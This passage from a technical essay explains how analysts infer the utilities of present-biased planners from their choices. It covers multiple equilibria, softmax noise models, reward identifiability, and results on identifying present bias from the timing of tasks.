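Under stationary randomising, the earlier indifference condition gives q = 1.1/c. The likelihood is highest at q = 1/4, or c = 4.4, where it is only 0.105. It is 0.093 at c = 3 and 0.078 at c = 10. Under this assumption, c = 3 therefore fits nearly as well as the best value, but it is impossible under any cyclical solution. An analyst who allowed all the cyclical and randomised solutions could conclude only that c is above 1.1.

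A planner that reasons back from a deadline of day 39 acts on day 3 if the length of its cycle divides 36 and is more than three days. The cycle can then be 4, 6, 9, 12, 18 or 36 days, so c lies in one of six separate ranges, the lowest from 3.3 to 4.4 and the highest from 38.5 to 39.6. If the deadline is day 40, the length must divide 37, and c can only be between 39.6 and 40.7. An analyst who is wrong about the deadline by one day could therefore overestimate the effort ninefold.

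Suppose the analyst considers every cyclical solution equally likely and uses a prior that treats all values of c up to 11 as equally probable. After the observation, the probability that c is below 4.4 is 23 percent. If the prior extends to 110 instead, that probability is 7 percent. The analyst's choice of upper limit largely determines the answer because the likelihood falls so slowly as c rises.

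The assumptions still lead to different conclusions about c when we observe the planner more often. Suppose the same person does three such chores, finishing on days 3, 0 and 6. If they may follow a different cyclical solution each time, c must be above 6.6. If all cyclical solutions are equally likely, the best estimate is between 6.6 and 7.7. The longest-wait rule is inconsistent with the data. The person acted on three of the twelve days they faced the decision, so under stationary randomising the best estimate of q is still 1/4 and the best estimate of c is still 4.4. When c is 4.4, no cyclical solution delays a chore until day 6.

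### Unknown weights

An analyst who doesn't want to commit to one solution can give each of them a weight. The likelihood is then a mixture:

P(behaviour | θ) = w₁P₁(behaviour | θ) + w₂P₂(behaviour | θ) + ...,

where θ stands for the utilities and other parameters, Pₖ is the probability under solution k, and the weights wₖ add up to 1. The weights may themselves depend on θ and on the person's circumstances.

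In the drug example, suppose someone who starts clean abstains for three days. The probability of this is 1 in the virtuous solution, 0 in the addictive one and 0.38 in the randomised one between them. With equal weights on the three solutions, the likelihood is 0.46. The observation also raises the probability of the virtuous solution from one third to 73 percent.

The weights must apply to whole policies. If the virtuous and addictive solutions each have a weight of 1/2, the probability of three days of abstinence is 1/2. An analyst who drew a solution separately for each day would get 1/8. That calculation also describes a planner with no stable prediction of its later selves, which contradicts the assumption of sophistication.

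If the weights are unknown, the analyst can let them take any value and keep every θ for which some weights reproduce the data. This approach, called set identification, gives bounds on θ. Suppose many people share the preferences in the drug example, but the analyst doesn't know the utility, v, that a clean person gets from using. If some clean people abstain and others use, v must be between the earlier limits of about 1.82 and 5.5. The proportions who abstain and use don't narrow this range, because weights could explain any proportions.

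Bounds avoid an assumption about selection, but they may be too wide to be useful. De Paula describes how Bajari, Hong and Ryan estimate the weights together with the payoffs. They let the weights depend on only a few features of the situation, so that data from varied circumstances can supply enough equations. If that restriction is wrong, the estimated payoffs are likely to be wrong too. The analyst must also find every solution for each trial value of the parameters. That soon becomes impractical even in small games, and the NAND-gate example suggests that it can also be hard for one planner.

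Estimated weights may no longer hold after a policy changes. De Paula quotes the game theorist Roger Myerson's point that anything that draws players' attention to one solution may lead them to expect it and so follow it. If a tax office starts sending letters that suggest doing the paperwork on a Sunday, the letters may move people from one cycle to another without changing their preferences. Weights estimated before the letters would then give wrong predictions.

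Another common approach is to assume that everyone with the same preferences and circumstances follows the same solution, without saying which. De Paula considers this reasonable for people who share norms and conventions. The analyst can then estimate the behaviour of later selves directly from the data, without solving the game, and work out which utilities would make the current self's choice a best response to it. Suppose people who still have the chore to do finish it with probability 1/4 each day. A self that waits expects to wait four days, at a burden of c/2 + 2.2. If it is indifferent between waiting and doing the chore now, c is 4.4.

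The method fails if the data come from several solutions. If half the people act on day 0 and the other half on day 7, an estimate from the pooled data would assign each person a prediction that none of them holds.

Researchers are still developing methods for incomplete models. *Indirect inference in incomplete and partially identified econometric models* (2026) extends indirect inference, which is used for models that are easy to simulate but whose likelihood is too hard to compute. The usual version fits a simpler statistical model to the real data, then looks for parameters whose simulated data give a similar fit. In an incomplete model, each set of parameters corresponds to many possible data-generating processes, so the new version compares the real data with a set of fits. *Identification and Counterfactual Analysis in Incomplete Models with Support and Moment Restrictions* shows how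 to bound what would happen under a new policy without simulating a model that predicts several outcomes.

### Noise that the planner foresees

Noise does not necessarily remove the need for selection rules. A softmax rule gives every action a definite probability once the actions have values, but those values depend on what the planner expects its later selves to do. Models differ on whether the planner expects those selves to make errors.

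In the model of Evans and colleagues, it does. They define two functions in terms of each other:

C(a; s, d) ∝ exp(α × EU(s, a, d))

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + average of EU(s′, a′, d + 1).

Here U is utility, k sets the strength of hyperbolic discounting, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. EU(s, a, d) is the value of taking action a in state s as judged from d steps earlier, and C(a; s, d) is the probability of choosing a based on that value. The planner's actual choices always use d = 0.

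The two types of planner differ only in how they predict a′. A naive planner uses C(a′; s′, d + 1), as if its later self would judge the options from today's distance. A sophisticated planner uses C(a′; s′, 0), the rule its later self will actually follow. It still discounts the consequences from today's distance, so it may dislike the choices it correctly predicts.

McKelvey and Palfrey (1998), in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*, had developed a similar idea for games played in stages. In an agent quantal response equilibrium, players choose noisily and assume that everyone else does too. The model assigns each of a player's decisions to a separate agent. Evans and colleagues' sophisticated planner fits this description, except that an inconsistent planner's selves have different goals, while an ordinary player's agents share theirs.

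Skalse and Abate instead calculate the values for a planner without noise, giving tied options equal probability, and then apply the softmax rule to those values. Their planner correctly foresees its later preferences but not its later errors.

The Crossroads variant shows the difference. At the start, the planner can take 0.6 or enter. After entering, it can take 1 or wait one step for x. The weights are 1/(1+t), and α is 10.

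| x | Probability of entering if the planner foresees its errors | Probability of entering with softmax applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.325 | 0.269 |
| 2.0 | 0.458 | 0.458 |
| 2.2 | 0.670 | 0.791 |

When x is 2.2, the later self values waiting at 1.1 and taking the smaller reward at 1, so it waits with probability 0.731. If the planner foresees this, it values entering at 0.269 × 0.5 + 0.731 × 0.733 = 0.671. If it instead expects to wait with certainty, it values entering at 0.733, so it is more likely to enter. In both models, the later self takes the smaller reward 27 percent of the time.

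The jump at x = 2 remains when softmax is applied afterwards. The probability of entering is 0.269 for every x below 2, because the planner expects to take the 1, so the size of the delayed reward doesn't matter. Just above 2, the probability is 0.661. An analyst therefore can't tell an x of 1.2 from one of 1.9 using entry decisions alone.

Suppose the analyst sees the planner enter in half of a large number of trials. If the planner foresees its errors, this implies x is about 2.04. Under the other model, no value of x gives a probability of 1/2. The closest is 0.458, at x = 2, so the best estimate is an exact tie, which would be an unlikely coincidence. If α is also unknown, the analyst can instead fit the data by assuming more noise, since all probabilities approach 1/2 as α approaches 0. The later self's choices would then have to look equally noisy.

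The right placement depends on what the noise represents. Someone who has often ordered dessert by mistake or on a whim may well expect to do it again, and it would be odd for a sophisticated planner to predict its bias exactly but ignore its errors. But the noise may also represent the analyst's ignorance. If a planner stays at home because of rain that the analyst didn't record, there was no error for the planner to foresee.

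### How noise changes the value of a choice

Foreseen errors can make a planner avoid options even if its preferences are consistent. Suppose someone can have 0.9 for certain or go on to a choice between 1 and 0. There is no discounting, and α is 2. They will pick the 1 with probability 0.88, so the choice is worth only 0.88 to them, and they would rather have the 0.9. They would also give up as much as 0.12 to have the worse option removed. An analyst who sees someone give something up to restrict their own choices can't assume that they are present-biased, because they may only be worried about making a mistake.

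The entropy bonus used by Bayraktar and colleagues has the opposite effect. Their planner also follows a softmax rule, but because it is rewarded for randomness, it does not regard a random choice as an error. Here is what the choice between 1 and 0 is worth under each interpretation of the same behaviour.

| Interpretation of the noise | Value of the choice beforehand |
|---|---|
| Errors that the planner foresees | 0.88 |
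| Errors that the planner does not foresee | 1.00 |
| Random choice that the planner enjoys | 1.06 |

The last value is higher than the value of the best option because it includes the bonus. Models where the noise comes from temporary tastes give the same value, apart from a constant for each choice. A planner with such tastes values having a choice because it expects to pick whichever option suits it at the time.

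With a bonus that matches α = 10, the probabilities of entering in the Crossroads variant become 0.392, 0.545 and 0.730 for the values of x in the earlier table. All three are higher than for a planner that foresees the same random behaviour but gets no bonus from it. An analyst therefore has to decide what the noise represents as well as how large it is.

The naive planner in Evans and colleagues' model overestimates its later errors as well as misjudging its later preferences. Suppose it will choose between rewards of 1 and 0.8 in nine steps, with k = 1 and α = 10. At the time of the choice, it will pick the larger reward with probability 0.88. From nine steps away, however, it discounts both rewards to a tenth of their value, which shrinks the difference between them to 0.02, so it predicts that it will pick the larger one with probability only 0.55. The same would happen with exponential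 discounting, under which naive and sophisticated planners are supposed to behave alike. In Skalse and Abate's version they do, because the planner works out its values before the softmax rule is applied.

### One likelihood when the problem has an end

If a problem always ends within a fixed number of steps and each self foresees the noise in later selves' choices, there is exactly one solution. The last self's options have fixed values, which the softmax rule turns into one set of probabilities. Tied options get equal probabilities, so ties don't create additional solutions. The self before it can then calculate one value for each of its own options, and so on back to the start. Each step is a smooth function of the utilities, so the likelihood is smooth too.

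A smooth likelihood can still be very steep. With α = 100 instead of 10, the probability of entering in the Crossroads variant rises from 0.3 percent at x = 1.98 to 94 percent at x = 2.02, so small errors in x still matter near the tie.

Applying softmax afterwards also gives a single likelihood in these problems, because equal mixing settles all ties before the noise is added. That likelihood has jumps, however, so gradient-based fitting methods may get stuck. Skalse and Abate define their noisy planners only for problems with a fixed end. Extending the method to open-ended problems would require a selection rule, since there may be several noise-free solutions, each with its own table of values.

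### Several likelihoods when it has none

As described earlier, Bayraktar and colleagues used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to prove that a noisy solution exists even without a last self, for any entropy bonus of positive size λ.

To apply the theorem, they must show that guesses about future values within some bounded region always lead to values in the same region. This is hard because they allow actions to vary continuously, like an amount of saving, and the entropy of such a choice can be an arbitrarily large negative number if the planner concentrates on a narrow range of actions. They assume that small changes in an action have only small effects on rewards and on the probabilities of the next states, and that the set of possible actions has no infinitely sharp corners. The size of the entropy then grows no faster than the logarithm of the values in the guess, which is slow enough for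 such a region to exist.

This difficulty disappears when the planner has only a few actions to choose from. The entropy of a choice between two actions, for example, is always between 0 and 0.69. A similar argument covers planners who foresee their errors and get no bonus, as long as discounted rewards have a finite sum.

The result means that every set of utilities has at least one stationary softmax policy. Such a policy gives every available action a positive probability, so any finite series of available choices is possible. In the chore example without noise, by contrast, the rule of acting at once gave the observed behaviour zero probability for every c.

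Bayraktar and colleagues let λ shrink to zero to reach a solution without noise. The entropy may grow as λ shrinks, but only about as fast as the logarithm of 1/λ, so the total bonus still goes to zero. They prove similar results in continuous time and show that discrete-time solutions converge to continuous-time ones as the time steps get shorter.

These theorems don't imply that the noisy solution is unique, and Cao and Wang's uniqueness result doesn't cover very small amounts of noise. De Paula gives an example of multiple solutions in a game between two players with private, random tastes. Each player gains from taking part if the other is likely to do so. With the same payoffs and noise, the game has solutions in which each player takes part with probability 0.047, 0.204 or almost 1.

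The drug example behaves the same way. Suppose the person follows a softmax rule, foresees their own errors and responds only to whether they are clean or hooked. Using while clean has a utility of 3, and the other numbers are as before.

| Noise precision (α) | Probability that a clean person abstains, in each solution |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.14, 0.88 or 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.04, 0.81 or almost 1 |

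With a lot of noise, even someone who means to stay clean will often slip, so they have less reason to abstain today and only one prediction can be correct. With less noise, the virtuous, addictive and intermediate solutions all return. An analyst who estimates α must therefore expect the number of solutions to change during the search. At a precision of 3, the probability of three days of abstinence is 0.3 percent, 67 percent or almost 100 percent, depending on the solution.

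Repeated observations can sometimes reveal such a mixture. If everyone follows one stationary solution and the errors are independent, knowing whether a clean person abstained yesterday doesn't help predict whether they will abstain today. Suppose α is 3, and half the people follow the solution in which they abstain with probability 0.14, while the other half follow the one in which they abstain with probability 0.999. On the first day, 57 percent of them abstain. Of those who do, 89 percent abstain again on the second day. But the analyst would see the same pattern if everyone followed the same kind of solution and some people enjoyed the drug less.

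## How stable the inferred utilities are

Even with a likelihood, an analyst can fail to learn a planner's utilities in three ways. Many sets of utilities may fit the same behaviour, a small change in the data or the assumptions may change the estimate a lot, or no set of utilities may fit. The first problem also affects planners with consistent preferences, while the jumps in a sophisticated planner's behaviour make the other two more likely.

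### Rewards that behaviour cannot separate

Under a softmax rule, the probabilities in a state depend only on the differences between the values of the actions there, so adding the same number to all of those values leaves the probabilities unchanged. Skalse and Abate say that two reward functions differ by "sophisticated potential shaping" if the resulting action values differ by a number Φ(s), which may vary between states but is the same for every action in a state. They prove that, when the problem has a fixed end and the analyst knows the discount function and the noise precision, two reward functions produce the same noisy sophisticated behaviour exactly when they differ in this way.

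For an exponential planner, such changes add δΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. No general formula exists for sophisticated planners, because earlier selves see a later reward from different distances and weight it differently. Skalse and Abate instead find the new rewards by backward induction. They lower the rewards in the last states by Φ(s), then adjust the rewards one layer earlier to offset that change, and so on back to the start. This works for any choice of Φ, so each state has one free number. With 100 states and 5 actions in each, there are 500 unknown rewards, and even perfect data supply only 400 equations.

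This ambiguity matters if the analyst wants to know what the person would choose without present bias, since they must then combine the inferred rewards with a different discount function. It does no harm if they only want to predict the same planner in the same problem. Skalse and Abate give the example of a planner that can either exit now or follow a path to a reward t steps away. Adding y to the reward for exiting and y/d(t) to the reward on the path, where d(t) is the planner's weight on a delay of t, makes the planner value both options y more, so its behaviour stays the same. A planner with another discount function, d′, would value exiting y more but the path y × d′(t)/d(t) more, which can change its choice.

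Suppose the reward on the path is four steps away and the planner's weights are 1/(1+t), so d(4) is 1/5. The table compares the original rewards with those for y = −4.

| Rewards | Exit now | Path, after four steps | Hyperbolic planner's margin for the path | Margin under exponential discounting, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 15 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 9.84 − 2 = 7.84 |
| With y = −4 | −2 | −5 | −1 + 2 = 1 | −3.28 + 2 = −1.28 |

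The same behaviour fits a person choosing between two gains and a person choosing between two losses. An adviser correcting for their hyperbolic discounting would recommend the path in one case and the exit in the other.

Skalse and Abate generalise this in two theorems. If two discount functions differ at any delay that fits within the problem, there is an environment in which every reward function can be paired with a second one that produces the same behaviour under one discount function and different behaviour under the other. If the discount functions differ in the weight they give to the next step, this happens in any environment where the planner's actions affect the chance of reaching some state before the end, which includes nearly all environments. The second reward function can also have a different best policy under exponential discounting. Both theorems cover noisy naive and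 resolute planners as well as sophisticated ones.

The theorems show that a misleading twin exists, but an analyst may have good reason to reject it. In the example, an analyst who knows that neither reward is negative can rule out every y below −2. For every remaining value of y, the exponential planner prefers the path by at least 3.28, so the advice is the same.

### Working backwards from entry decisions

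The Crossroads variant shows all three failures with only one unknown reward, x. At the start, the planner either takes a reward of 0.6 or enters. After entering, it either takes a reward of 1 or waits one step for x. As before, the weights are 1/(1+t) and α is 10. Suppose that noise is applied after planning, as in Skalse and Abate's model, and that the analyst sees only how often the planner enters.

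| Share of runs in which the planner enters | Values of x that fit |
|---|---|
| Below 0.269 | None |
| 0.269 | Every x below 2 |
| Between 0.269 and 0.661 | None, except that 0.458 fits x = 2 |
| Above 0.661 | One value, for example 2.05 at 0.70 and 2.46 at 0.90 |

The constant rate below 2 and the gap above it both come from the jump described earlier.

Because real data are finite, the observed rate can fall in the gap, and maximum likelihood still returns an estimate. The best-fitting values with 100 runs are as follows.

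| Number of entries | Best-fitting x |
|---|---|
| Up to 36 | Any x below 2 |
| 37 to 56 | Exactly 2 |
| 57 to 66 | None, since the likelihood keeps rising as x falls towards 2 and then drops at 2 |
| 67 or more | One value above 2 |

The result is more abrupt if the analyst dismisses an exact tie as too unlikely. With 46 entries, every x below 2 fits equally well, and better than any x above 2. With 47 entries, the best fit is an x as close to 2 as possible while still above it.

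Gradient methods, which repeatedly move the estimate in the direction that improves the fit, can also get stuck because the likelihood is flat below 2. A search that starts at 1.5 stays there whatever the data are. If the true x is 2.2, the planner enters in 79 percent of runs, yet the software may report that the search has converged at 1.5. A search that starts above 2 can step over the jump and get stuck below 2.

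A posterior distribution at least shows the uncertainty. Suppose the analyst's prior for x is uniform from 0 to 4, and the planner enters in 50 of 100 runs. The posterior probability that x is above 2 is 86 percent, nearly all of it between 2 and 2.05. The other 14 percent is spread evenly from 0 to 2. If the uniform prior extends down to −10, the probability that x is below 2 rises from 14 to about 50 percent, because the flat part of the likelihood covers a wider range. The value with the highest likelihood, x = 2, has a posterior probability of zero under either prior.

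The posterior also does not show how badly the other values fit. If x were just above 2, the planner would enter 50 times or fewer in less than one sample in a thousand. To notice this, the analyst has to simulate data from the fitted model and compare them with the observations.

### Choices at the later state

The later self's choices are more informative. It waits with probability 0.018 if x is 1.2, 0.378 if x is 1.9 and 0.731 if x is 2.2. Each waiting rate corresponds to exactly one x, and 100 choices near the tie give an estimate of x with a standard error of about 0.04.

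It is difficult to observe enough of the planner's later choices to infer x. When x is below 2, the planner enters in only 27 percent of runs, so 100 runs provide about 27 later choices. If α were 100 instead of 10, the planner would enter about once in 22,000 runs. A higher α means less noise, which makes behaviour easier to predict, but the analyst then rarely sees the choices that would reveal x.

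Even when x is known, a small change in the later self's choices can reverse the sign of another estimate. Suppose entering itself brings an unknown reward e, and the planner enters in half of its runs. Entering must then be worth 0.6 in total. If the later self waits 49 percent of the time, x is 1.992 and the planner expects to take the 1, so e is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. If the later self waits 51 percent of the time, x is 2.008 and the planner expects to wait, so e is 0.6 − 0.669 = −0.069.

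If e is unknown, every entry rate fits some utilities. In general, an analyst who leaves more rewards free will less often find that no utilities fit, but more often find that many do.

If the planner foresees its own errors, the estimates of e in this example are 0.020 and 0.014, so the instability disappears. But the ambiguity about x mostly remains, because the probability of entering is between 0.265 and 0.269 for any x from 0 to 1.5. An analyst who saw only entry decisions would need about 50,000 runs to tell those two rates apart.

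### Early tests of joint inference

Evans and colleagues tested inference with several unknowns at once. Each restaurant in their simulated town had one utility on arrival and another a step later. The analyst had to infer these utilities along with the walker's beliefs about which restaurants were open, the discount parameter k, the noise precision α, and whether the walker was consistent, naive or sophisticated. They gave each unknown a uniform prior over a limited range, divided the ranges into a grid and calculated the posterior by enumerating the combinations.

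The inferred utilities depend on what is inferred about noise, naivety and discounting, and vice versa. Alice set off for the vegetarian cafe but stopped at the donut shop, so either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must like the cafe more than the donuts, but not by enough to resist them. For Beth, who took the longer route, the fit is best when the utility of the cafe balances the strength of discounting. If she liked the cafe much more, she could have walked past the donut shop without giving in.

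When the walker ate donuts on two days out of three, the inferred probability that they preferred the cafe was 0.59. This figure also depended on the prior for noise, and it rose when the researchers assigned high noise a lower probability. They showed the same three walks to 50 people, and 54 percent thought the walker preferred the cafe. The researchers describe this as a majority that agrees with the model, but their interval of 47 to 61 percent includes an even split. An ordinary binomial calculation for 50 people gives a wider interval of about 40 to 68 percent.

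In another experiment, people saw no earlier walks and didn't know whether the walker's beliefs were accurate. Thirty-one people explained a walk like Alice's in their own words, and 40 explained one like Beth's. They cited mistaken beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The model's top three explanations were the same as people's. The model scored temptation lower because it produces these walks only for a narrow range of utilities.

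These tests are encouraging for short problems, but they compare the inferences with human guesses rather than known preferences. Evans and colleagues call for other standards. The walks were short and the planner foresaw its own noise, so each set of parameters had a single likelihood. The tests therefore don't show how well the method would work when there are several solutions.

### What the timing of a task reveals

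Economists have tried to infer present bias from when people file taxes, pay fines or choose health plans, and some have taken last-minute completion as a sign of it. *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2021) shows that such data alone cannot establish present bias. In its model, a person has until a deadline to do a task once. The payoff from doing the task is drawn anew each period from a distribution that the person knows but the analyst doesn't. Someone with no present bias may therefore wait in the hope of a more convenient day.

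They prove that the probability of doing the task, if it is still undone, never falls as the deadline approaches, whatever the person's β and δ. They also prove the converse for sophisticated and fully naive people. Given any non-falling series of probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, any penalty for missing the deadline, and any β and δ below 1, some distribution of payoffs produces exactly those probabilities.

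For example, suppose there are two periods, δ is 1, and missing the deadline costs 10. The cost of doing the task is low with probability 0.2, medium with probability 0.3, and high with probability 0.5.

| β | Low, medium and high cost | Burden of waiting in period 1 | Burden of missing the deadline in period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 8, 12 | 7.6 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1, 4, 12 | 3.2 | 5 |

Both people do the task in the first period only if the cost is low, and in the second if it is low or medium, so the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.5 for each of them. A naive person with β = 0.5 and the same costs would behave the same way. More observations would confirm the two probabilities but would not help the analyst tell which of the three people they came from.

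Analysts usually get around this by assuming a particular shape for the distribution. Heidhues and Strack test how much the choice of shape matters by simulating a person with no present bias and uniformly distributed payoffs over five periods. They assume the analyst knows δ, the mean and variance of the payoffs, and the exact probability of doing the task in each period. The estimates below are for a person assumed to be sophisticated.

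| Assumed distribution | Estimated β (true value 1) | Squared error of the fitted probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.00 | 0 |
| Normal | 0.82 | 0.003 |
| Logistic | 0.76 | 0.003 |
| Laplace | 0.64 | 0.009 |
| Extreme value | 0.57 | 0.040 |

A normal distribution fits so well that the mistake would be hard to detect in real data. Observing more periods doesn't reliably help. In a variant with a naive person whose true β is 0.9, the estimates moved further from the truth as the number of periods grew.

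Even these results depend on the convention that an indifferent person waits. Heidhues and Strack note in *Identifying Procrastination from the Timing of Choices* that without a rule for ties, an analyst could explain any data by supposing that doing the task never lowers the person's utility.

### What repeated choices reveal

Repeated choices among several options provide more information, but not enough without further assumptions. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* proves that, once the analyst fixes the utility of one option in every state, exactly one set of utilities reproduces a sophisticated planner's choice probabilities for any given β and δ. Choice data alone therefore can't reveal present bias. Fixing one option's utility is also a substantive assumption, because it affects many predictions about what would happen under new conditions.

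A common remedy is to find two situations that offer the same immediate utility but different futures. In the paper's margarine example, shoppers are loyal to the brand they bought last, which affects the utility of later purchases. Other brands' prices don't affect the immediate utility of switching to a new brand, but they help predict future prices and so how much the new loyalty will matter. If those prices change how often shoppers switch to the brand instead of buying another kind of spread, the shoppers must be looking ahead. Repeat purchases of the usual brand can't be used this way, because they leave loyalty unchanged. Two such comparisons give two polynomial equations in β and δ. Apart from special cases, at most J² pairs of values solve them in a stationary problem with J states. If no pair solves them, the data are inconsistent with the model.

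The limit is weaker than it sounds because J² is 14,400 with the 120 states of the margarine problem, although extra comparisons narrow the set. Exponential planners pose a similar problem on a smaller scale. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) shows that one comparison leaves a finite number of possible discount factors, sometimes more than one. The published version, *Identifying the discount factor* (2020), extends this to problems with a deadline.

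The estimates can also be imprecise, even when only one pair of values solves the equations. The paper on present bias simulates a million people over three periods with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.5. Across 100 simulated data sets, the estimates of β and δ varied widely, but their product stayed close to 0.4. An exponential model fitted to such data gave a discount factor of 0.40. This happens because the two models are hard to tell apart over short delays. The present-biased person weights the next two periods by 0.4 and 0.2, and an exponential planner with a factor of 0.4 weights them by 0.4 and 0.16.

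Tsubota (2021), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, reports a more favourable result for sophisticated planners who face a deadline. An analyst can determine β, δ and the utilities exactly from how the planners' choice probabilities change over time. This doesn't contradict Heidhues and Strack, because models of this kind usually assume that the analyst knows the distribution of the random tastes.

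*Identification of Time-Inconsistent Models* applies related methods to a programme that provided insecticide-treated bed nets in rural Orissa, India. It estimates that just over two thirds of the sample had time-inconsistent preferences, and that both the sophisticated and the naive among them were considerably present-biased. Under its assumptions, the data determine the preferences of consistent and sophisticated people exactly, but give only bounds for naive and partly sophisticated people.

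Having several solutions need not prevent the analyst from inferring utilities, because the analyst can estimate later selves' behaviour directly from the data. In the drug example with a noise precision of 3, a clean person abstains with probability 0.14, 0.88 or 0.999, depending on the solution. If the analyst knows the discount factors, the noise precision and the utility of abstaining, and observes choices in both states, the analyst can infer the same utility of using the drug from any of the three patterns. The analyst still needs a rule for selecting among solutions to predict what the person would do if that utility changed.

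If different people follow different solutions, the analyst must first estimate each person's choice probabilities separately, which takes a long record for every person.

### Remedies and their limits

Observing the same person in different environments can distinguish utilities that a single environment cannot. In the example of the exit and the path, suppose the analyst moves the reward on the path from four steps away to one step away. A planner with the original rewards then compares 2 with 15/2 and takes the path, while a planner with the alternative rewards compares −2 with −5/2 and exits.

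Jumps can help an analyst who controls the environment. In the Crossroads variant, suppose the analyst varies r, the immediate reward after entering, which had been 1, and tells the planner in advance. The planner expects to wait if r is below x/2 and to take r otherwise. If x is 1.6, the entry rate drops from 34 to 12 percent as r passes 0.8. The analyst can infer x from where the drop occurs, even though every x below 2 gives the same entry rate when r is 1. This works only if changing the environment doesn't change the utilities. In an open-ended problem, the change may also lead the person to follow a different solution.

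A planner's response to offers of commitment gives another kind of evidence. If x is 1.9, the planner stays out because it expects that it would take the 1 if it entered. Entering with a guarantee of waiting would be worth 0.633, so the planner would give up as much as 0.033 at the start for a binding promise to wait. If x were 1.2, it would give up nothing. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* suggests that willingness to restrict one's future choices may be a more promising source of evidence than comparisons like the margarine one.

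A person may also decline commitment for reasons unrelated to consistency. Naive people see no need for it. In Heidhues and Strack's model, even a sophisticated, present-biased person never wants an earlier deadline, because it would leave fewer chances of a low cost. Conversely, someone with consistent preferences may pay to remove an option they fear choosing by mistake.

Heidhues and Strack propose asking people at each stage how much they would pay to keep the task open rather than, for example, have someone else file their taxes immediately. If people hope for a better day, this amount should fall quickly as fewer days remain. Present bias makes it fall more slowly. In their simulation with no present bias, five periods of such data were consistent with any β from 0.82 to 1.28, even with δ known to be 1. Twenty periods determined β closely if the analyst knew δ, but otherwise could not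 rule out a β of 0.84.

When the data give only a range, the analyst can report that range. An entry rate of 27 percent in the Crossroads variant supports only the conclusion that x is below 2. That may be enough to predict behavior. If the reward for stopping fell to 0.4, the planner would usually enter for every x in the range, since entering is worth 0.5.

But a wrong model can also produce a narrow range of inferred utilities. Suppose the planner enters in 50 of 100 runs, and the analyst keeps every x whose predicted entry rate is between 40 and 60 percent, which is within two standard errors of the observed rate. Only x = 2 meets this condition. The estimate looks perfectly precise, but the analyst would get it from any planner that entered about half the time for reasons the model leaves out. Comparing the estimate with the later self's choices would help reveal the error.

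For open-ended problems, the analyst can estimate the utilities under each solution they can find and under several selection rules. If the estimates barely change, the choice of solution matters little for that data set. If they change a lot, as with the chore finished on day 3, the analyst should report each estimate with the rule used to obtain it. The search may miss solutions, and the rule that fits best may just be the most flexible. A better test is to estimate the utilities and select the rule from one set of choices, then use them to predict the person's behaviour in a situation where the rules disagree.
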